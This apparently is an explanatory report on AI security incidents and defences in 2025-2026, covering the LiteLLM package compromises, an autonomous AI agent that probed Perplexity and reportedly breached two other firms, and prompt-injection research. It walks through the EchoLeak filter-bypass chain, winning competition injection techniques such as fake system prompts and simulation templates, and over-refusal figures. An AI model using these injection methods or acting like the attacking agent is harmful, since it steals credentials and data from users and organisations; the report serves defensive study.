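According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on March 19 attackers moved version labels in the public repository for Trivy's automated scanning component to malicious code. Anyone who controls a repository can move its labels. Projects that downloaded the scanner by label received the malicious release without changing anything themselves. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build system, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM packages.

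On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and left its public source code unchanged, so a customer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.7 carried the malicious code in the file for the gateway's server, so it ran when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a second file that Python processes automatically at start-up, so the code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

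The malware searched the places where developers usually keep passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. The malware also collected environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include API keys for models. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address chosen to look like one of LiteLLM's own.

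A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another process, and so on. A developer named McMahon noticed his computer had run out of memory, traced the problem to the new package and published his findings. Version 1.82.7 lacked the start-up file, so it would probably have attracted less attention by itself.

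### Who was exposed

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the downloads much better. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, they would have downloaded only 68,000 copies in 40 minutes, even if every copy had been malicious. Over the longer period, they would have installed it about 258,000 times, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations fetch the newest version.

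Some of the users at risk had not chosen to install LiteLLM. Another package they used, such as a toolkit for building agents, had installed it for them. Users who had already locked their software to an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe, as were customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service and those who ran its official container image.

The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads. An automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times, and a download on a machine without valuable credentials gives the attackers little. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counts 434,000 affected software pipelines (automated processes that build and test code), more than three times PyPI's download count. Both figures could be right if companies kept internal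 copies that served many pipelines, or if the larger figure includes pipelines that could have installed the package but may not have. PyPI's count is a more reliable measure of the malware's spread because PyPI distributed the files.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP, the criminal group that claimed responsibility, made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through several other software projects, ending with Telnyx, a telephone service whose package the attackers altered on March 27. Datadog advises assuming that every machine or build job that installed a malicious version exposed all its credentials. Removing the package isn't enough, because the attackers may already have those credentials.

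### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing its container images so that users could verify where they came from. On October 21, 2026, according to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. Its malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely.

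A valid signature shows that a file came from the holder of the signing key, but not that the file was free of tampering before it was signed, so checking the signature on this release didn't protect even the most careful users. The official container image, which had been safe in March, didn't protect users this time either. The table compares users who installed LiteLLM while the malicious versions were available.

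| What the user installed | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest package from PyPI | Exposed | Exposed |
| Newest official container image | Safe | Exposed |
| An earlier version, fixed in advance | Safe | Safe |

PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the package. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses packages newer than, for example, three days. Either would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, unless they chose to update on the day of an attack. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. For a cooldown to work, somebody must examine new packages during the wait. PyPI has researchers who do this, but McMahon's discovery came from a user who installed the newest version immediately, and there would be fewer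 such users if everyone waited.

PyPI recommends that package publishers replace long-lived publishing tokens with credentials that expire almost immediately. LiteLLM adopted this system after March. It makes a stolen token much less useful, but an attacker who controls the legitimate release pipeline can still publish through it.

Using fewer packages also helps. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI company. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's gateway, which can send requests to Mistral's models, because its developers had written that connection themselves instead of using the package.

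Users extend the AI agent OpenClaw with "skills", a new kind of package containing instructions and code that teach it new tasks. In February 2026, researchers at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported malicious packages posing as skills, with hidden routines that ran commands on the user's computer. Such packages are especially dangerous when the agent has wide access to the computer. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every published skill and blocks suspicious ones or adds a warning to them.

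### The attack on Perplexity

On December 2, 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to break into its systems. The target was Amazon Bedrock credentials that would give access to two leading models. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, and ThreatRoundup summarise the company's account.

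The attacker began in late October with a few requests from a handful of disposable accounts, apparently to learn how the service worked. ThreatRoundup adds that before the agent tried any accounts, it searched for leaked keys in public code, old versions of that code, software packages and container images. Ordinary key thieves search the same places.

On November 2 the agent switched to large sweeps. It sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes to some 28,000 possible endpoints, mostly to find out which existed. That averages about 62 requests a second, so the reported rate of more than 200 a second must have been a brief peak. The next day the agent sent two more bursts of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests, each lasting 15 minutes.

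Over the campaign, the attacker used more than 40 accounts with throwaway email addresses and about 290 proxy addresses, some of them on home internet connections. If the agent had spread the largest burst evenly across all the proxies, each would have sent about 13 requests a minute. A busy person with several browser tabs open could send that many, so a rate limit on each address might have missed the attack. Perplexity could recognise the pattern by looking at the combined traffic. Its agent platform, Perplexity Computer, flagged the probing in the application logs and alerted the security team.

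The agent tried several routes to the credentials:

- It gave Perplexity's page-fetching features addresses that led to the cloud metadata service and other internal systems, and used redirects and DNS rebinding to disguise them. Perplexity's checks on outgoing addresses blocked every attempt.
- It guessed the names of secret and configuration files in Perplexity's Amazon storage. Amazon's audit log recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 names over 14 hours, and the agent opened no private file.
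- It tried to gain wider permissions and to reach other customers' data. Perplexity's authorisation checks refused these requests.

The probing stopped within a week of the first large sweep. Perplexity has an obvious interest in reporting that its defences held, but the figures from Amazon's log give some support to its claim about the storage files. The defences were conventional, and nothing in the account suggests that Perplexity needed a special defence against AI, beyond the ability to cope with the speed and persistence of the requests.

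### What the attacker's server revealed

Some of the agent's probes tried to make Perplexity's systems contact an outside server, and this led the company to the attacker's machine while the attack was still under way. The machine was badly secured, with 207 open ports (points of connection), 29 of which showed lists of files to any visitor. Perplexity found more than 10,000 files there, including scripts, logs and the agent's working notes.

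The files showed that the agent had also attacked two other companies, which Perplexity did not name. At the first, it found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. Somebody had deleted the token from the current code, but it still worked. The agent reportedly used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace, then reached internal systems and AWS credentials. At the second company, it reportedly broke into a demonstration environment, arranged to keep its access, and took stored passwords, Kubernetes secrets and AWS keys.

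Perplexity notified both companies on November 4, and neither has commented publicly. It warns that these findings come from the agent's own logs, which may overstate what happened. A language model can mistake an error for a success, or describe a worthless test credential as a valuable one, and demonstration environments often contain such credentials. The logs are good evidence that the agent attacked both companies, but weaker evidence of how far it got. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent never obtained the Bedrock access it was seeking.

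### Attackers' use of testing tools

The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing with AI. An operator gives Cairn a goal, and Cairn then records observations as "facts" in a graph and passes tasks, called "intents", to worker agents. Each worker has its own isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security-testing tools, and can run commands, use the network and operate a web browser.

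The design lets an attack continue without much attention from the operator. In one campaign, a single worker created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once. The agent marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but Markovic reports that later tasks used 19 of them as starting points for something new. A simple scanning program would have moved on after a failure. A defender who blocks a probe may therefore face a different attempt on the same feature hours later.

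Others had used Cairn in attacks before. ThreatRoundup mentions a case in which attackers took over a server through a flaw unknown to its developers, and says that Unit 42 has also tracked abuse of the framework.

Cairn is one of several such tools. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked attacker who used two others, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike used a separate memory system to keep track of what it had discovered about the targets, and switched between scanning tools based on its own reasoning. Strix used several agents to find weaknesses and confirm that they were real, which spares a person from checking the many false alarms that automated scanners produce.

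By the autumn, Google was treating these frameworks as a distinct threat. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, gives advice on defending against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar tools. ARTEX is the framework behind the agents that Amazon watched collecting and grading stolen keys. The frameworks' developers offer them for authorised testing, and a company can run them against its own systems before an attacker does.

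### Whether attackers have broken the models themselves

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in May 2026 that attackers were targeting the components around AI models, such as connecting libraries, data connectors and agents' skills. The LiteLLM attack was one of its main examples. The group also concluded that attackers had not yet found a breakthrough way to bypass "the core security logic of frontier models", the most capable models available.

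Google's finding probably means that attackers hadn't found a general way to disable a model's protections or take control of it directly. Google doesn't define "core security logic", but the finding can't mean that models always refuse harmful requests, because the same report describes attackers who got past a model's safeguards by telling it to act as a security expert.

Google's evidence comes from Mandiant's investigations, its own research and its observations of how people use Gemini, its family of models. It therefore knows more about attacks on Gemini and on companies that call Mandiant for help than about attacks on rival providers. It also sells a frontier model and benefits if customers believe that such models are secure. Still, the finding fits the attackers' incentives. Criminals can use a model with a stolen key and can often find a company's data in the software connected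 to the model, so they have little reason to attempt a harder attack on the model itself.

The major cases later in the year followed the same pattern. The October attackers compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline. The agent that attacked Perplexity sought credentials for Bedrock and made no reported attempt to break Bedrock's models.

Google's later reports emphasize a change in how attackers work. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its September 2026 report *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and its November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, opens by describing a move from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. The May finding is best treated as a judgement about early 2026, because this shift doesn't show whether the models' own protections have held since the spring. The shift makes securing the surrounding software more urgent, because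 an agent can try thousands of addresses, file names and old credentials with little effort from its operator.

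## Manipulating the model through its inputs

An attacker may be able to steer a model without stealing a key or exploiting a flaw in the software around it, because the model responds to whatever text reaches it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Markers usually separate the parts of the input, but they are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow instructions in one part and treat another only as information.

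NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this comparison makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, which only predicts the next token. If a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model may follow that instruction.

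Safety training doesn't create the missing boundary. Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions, which makes bad outputs less likely in situations like those in the training. The model can still produce them, and an unusual input may make them likely again. Whether an attack works also depends partly on chance. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public competition on the same models, and many failed the second time.

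A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who sends the same text to many people. If a planted instruction works once in 500 tries, an email containing it sent to a thousand inboxes with AI assistants would succeed about twice.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the attacks have different authors and victims.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Who usually suffers | What the attacker gains |
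|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Other people, such as the targets of malicious software | Help that the provider forbids |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company that runs the application | Its system prompt, its data, or actions it meant to prevent |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider whose text the model reads | The user or the user's employer | Private data, money, or actions taken with the user's permissions |

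One message can combine two of them. A shopper might tell the shop's assistant to ignore its developer's instructions and then ask it for malicious software.

Jailbreakers usually try to make a forbidden request look like a permitted one. They present it as fiction or claim a professional need, as attackers did when they told a model to act as a security expert. They may also spread the request over several messages so that no single message looks harmful. Many people can use the same working jailbreak, including those who buy stolen access from resellers.

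A jailbreak can also partly succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test in which a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model refused every time, but in refusing it described how someone could put such a list together. People can therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak has worked. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an earlier model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

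Newer models resist known jailbreaks much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts can account for part of such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models score worse. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied training data, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

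### EchoLeak, from an email to leaked data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that they could steal data from a company by sending an employee one email. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's email and files to answer questions. The flaw has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, but most people call it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack through these steps:

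1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the human recipient. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but it missed these.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material and put everything into the model's input.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It copied sensitive details into a web address and included the address in its answer. The email had also told it not to mention the email, so the employee had no reason to suspect anything.
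4. Copilot's output filter removed links to outside websites if they were in the usual format. The attacker had the model use a less common format, which the filter missed. The employee would still have had to click the link for the data to leave.
5. To avoid the need for a click, the attacker had the model present the address as the location of an image. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically.
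6. Copilot's display would load images only from approved addresses. These included a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the service carried the data to the attacker's server.

Each safeguard in this chain blocked the simplest version of the attack. The last step resembles server-side request forgery. The attacker didn't need a Copilot account, but the employee had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", which means only that the employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment.

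Microsoft began fixing the problem in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on June 11. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak outside research. It also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

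Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, where the data left when the user clicked a link. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison expects the same problem in any system that combines private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send data out.

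### The 2025 competition to attack AI agents

EchoLeak shows that one product was vulnerable. A much larger test ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, when the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the competition, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

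Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a specific rule to break. In one, an attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts.

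They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4%, or one in 29. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Zou and colleagues also give success rates per user session, which are higher because a session can contain several attempts:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
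| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants chose their own targets and methods, so these figures don't show what would happen if someone moved the same text from a chat message into a document. But indirect attacks did better than direct ones for every goal where participants used both. Models may have had less training to resist instructions hidden in tool results.

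Many of the successful attacks imitated a trusted part of the input. Some contained a fake system prompt that replaced the developer's rules or added an exception to one of them. Others contained a fake version of the model's own reasoning, ending in the conclusion that the request was acceptable, or a false statement that a new session had begun under different rules.

Attacks often worked on more than one model. Those that beat the most resistant models tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, reused with only the task changed, got Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of the scenarios and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. MITRE's warning about attacks prepared on a model's own endpoint therefore applies across models too. More capable models were not consistently safer.

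Dziemian and colleagues report on Gray Swan's next competition, held in late 2025, which covered only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, as in EchoLeak. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant found a template for telling the model it was in a simulation, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

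Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, but might be able to adapt over several exchanges with the agent, which the competition didn't allow.

### Results for models in 2026

Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August and names the UK institute and its US counterpart as partners. Gray Swan reuses successful attacks as a benchmark, and developers publish their models' scores. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

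| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Small differences in these results mean little because the two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, and the models had different safeguards. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection but with Anthropic's other filters, and tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. Anthropic also leaves out models that people attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

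A model's score can change when the attacks do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a score of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. Anthropic's September figure, from a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, is more than twice as high. Even so, the best models have improved. In a late-2025 Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers with ten attempts had a 33.6% success rate against Opus 4.5. The figure for Fable 5.1 in the newer test is 0.7%.

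Fable 5.1 did far worse against an attacker that could practise. Gray Swan's automated tool Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each one. An older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, while a stronger version succeeded in 56.87% and in 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target, so these rates are a better measure of the defence's limits than of everyday risk.

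Another of Anthropic's safeguards caused most of these failures. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a classifier can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger Shade, and all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifier may have passed the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. The test shows that a filter against one kind of misuse can make another attack easier.

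Broader tests have found many vulnerable models. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark that includes several older models, injections compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. The injections also made agents worse at the user's task. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 77.5% of its tasks normally and 62.6% under attack. *FrontierBreach*, published in November by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

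The Claude figures above date from September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Besides general input and output filters, Anthropic uses classifiers called "probes" to look for planted instructions. They examine what each tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it. The table shows how the probes changed the share of successful Shade attempts. All the models used extended reasoning.

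| Test | Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Operating a computer screen | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. They had no measurable effect in the screen test, where Fable 5.1 had failed only twice in 2,800 attempts. Even with the probes on, the stronger Shade found at least one successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

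Checking actions as well as inputs gives an attacker two filters to beat. Anthropic's "auto mode", used in its programming agent Claude Code and in its products that control a browser, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a test with 110 browser scenarios, it reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none. However, testers had developed those attacks against an older model and had not adapted them to auto mode, and attackers who study a published defence can often find a way around it.

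Simple lists of forbidden phrases help much less. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and the EchoLeak email got past a classifier just by being worded as if it were written to a person.

The main drawback of filters is that they also stop legitimate work. Anthropic accepts that the hacking filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. They block fewer of these than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. In the Gray Swan benchmark, they sent 23% of all runs, and about half of the coding runs, to an older model. Those runs contained attacks, so the share in ordinary use should be much lower. But security researchers and system administrators whose normal work resembles hacking may often get answers from the older model.

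### Training models to refuse and to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy is an order of authority that a model learns to follow during training. The provider's rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Text in a web page or email has no authority of its own, and the model should treat it as information.

OpenAI trains its models to resist injections using GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps producing new ones. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of indirect attacks and Astra withstood 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to one in 476. Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks.

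These tests also used GPT-Red, so they may favour a model that trained against it. The Gray Swan benchmark is better evidence of how Astra would cope with an unfamiliar attacker, because people outside OpenAI wrote its attacks. On that benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is still a large improvement.

A model that follows the hierarchy too strictly becomes less useful, because documents often contain instructions that the user wants it to follow. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program using its installation guide, and an agent that treats every command in the guide as suspicious can't do so. OpenAI says its training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

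Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some legitimate ones, an effect Anthropic has measured in Claude Code. Anthropic tested 61 malicious requests and 61 that were harmless or had a legitimate security use, running each ten times without jailbreaks. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the others, while Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and helped with 96.9%. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 but helped with 99.0% of the others, so better training can avoid some of the unnecessary refusals.

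### Limiting what a model can do after reading untrusted text

Filters and training make a successful attack less likely. A developer can also plan for some attacks to succeed by limiting the damage they can do. David C recommends this approach and compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions. When a model reads text from someone, David C thinks its permissions should drop to that person's.

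Under this rule, the shop's assistant would lose its refund tool as soon as it opened a customer's email. It could still summarise the email and draft a refund, but a person or a fixed program would have to approve the payment. No wording in the email could make the assistant pay, because ordinary software would block the tool whatever the model wrote. If 50 of the 1,000 emails the assistant handles each day ask for refunds, those 50 refunds would need separate approval.

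Another design splits the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request and never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes the facts the second model extracts to the right step of the plan. A planted instruction can then corrupt a fact, such as an account number, but can't add a step. The design doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as "deal with whatever this customer is asking for". David C credits researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH with one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

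Developers can also remove one of Willison's three ingredients. An assistant that reads private files and outside email can't leak much if its answers can't contain links or load images, but its users lose clickable source links. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside email in some situations. Copilot may then miss a relevant message from a customer or supplier.

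A weaker limit is to make the agent get the user's approval before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this with a written policy on when its models must ask. In simulated office work, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests relied on ambiguous tasks and confusing permissions, so they measure carelessness more than resistance to attack. The policy is also only text in the model's input, so a successful injection could override it. A confirmation step in ordinary software would be harder to bypass, but users who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

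David C also advises companies to log tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries to get an injection right and the failed calls may reveal the attempt. David C suggests that a language model may not suit the job if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

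## Extracting the model, its training data and users' conversations

Some attackers can get what they want from a model's ordinary answers, without making it misbehave. A rival company can use the answers to train its own model. The answers may also contain text that the model memorised during training, and for a time researchers could use them to work out some of a model's parameters. An eavesdropper can infer what a conversation is about from the traffic that carries an answer, even though it is encrypted.

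### How answers become training data

A company that wants to copy a model's skill at fixing software might send it 50,000 faulty programs, save the answers, and train its own model on the pairs of programs and answers. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the company's model the student. Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and the student usually gets better at fixing other programs too. The attacker never sees the teacher's parameters and copies only the skills shown in the teacher's answers.

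A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The teacher can write the tasks or mark the attempts, work that would otherwise take experts a long time.

Attackers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. A model trained on the answer to a hard mathematics problem learns little about the next problem, but a model trained on the working may learn a method. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's working. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get the full version. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the user's language. They covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google concluded that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages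 other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces, but it doesn't say whether the attackers obtained any before then.

The people behind such attempts in 2025 were companies and researchers from around the world, and Google saw no state-backed hacking groups among them. It also says that distillation doesn't normally put a service's users at risk, so the harm falls on the developer. (Whether EU law would count it as a "confidentiality attack" is a separate question.)

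By September, Google was reporting much larger campaigns. According to SecurityBrief US, some involved more than 100 million prompts and covered images, audio and video as well as text. Google had presented the February case as an example of a method, so the thousandfold difference in size doesn't measure how fast the campaigns have grown.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

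| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that pool accounts, much as sellers of stolen keys do. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

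Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and information attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

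Distillation can cost far less than developing a leading model. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost $160,000 at $10 per million tokens. Long coding sessions would have cost more, but the attackers may have paid less than the list price.

The number of exchanges may overstate how much training data the companies obtained. US agencies later reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. That use would break Anthropic's regional restrictions but wouldn't necessarily produce training data. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two uses.

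### The US accusation and the replies

In a joint advisory on distillation dated September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused. (CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) The agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

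The advisory matches particular American models to particular Chinese ones. It says, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But some of its claims conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had first released R1 in January, so those two models could have contributed only to later updates, and the agencies' dates would still be too early.

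SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

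The agencies acknowledge that distillation is common. AI companies routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones, and Google offers its cloud customers tools for doing so. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that companies and open-source groups often distil other developers' systems in legitimate work, and that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. The accusation against the Chinese companies therefore depends on how they got access, whether they broke the providers' terms, and how much they took.

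People also disagree about how much distillation has helped these companies. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part", and uses this to defend limits on chip exports to China. Neither estimates how much of the progress came from distillation. SecureWorld notes that people have debated for two years whether Chinese companies are catching up through their own innovation or by using American research. It reads the advisory as claiming that at least part of their apparent efficiency came from American research.

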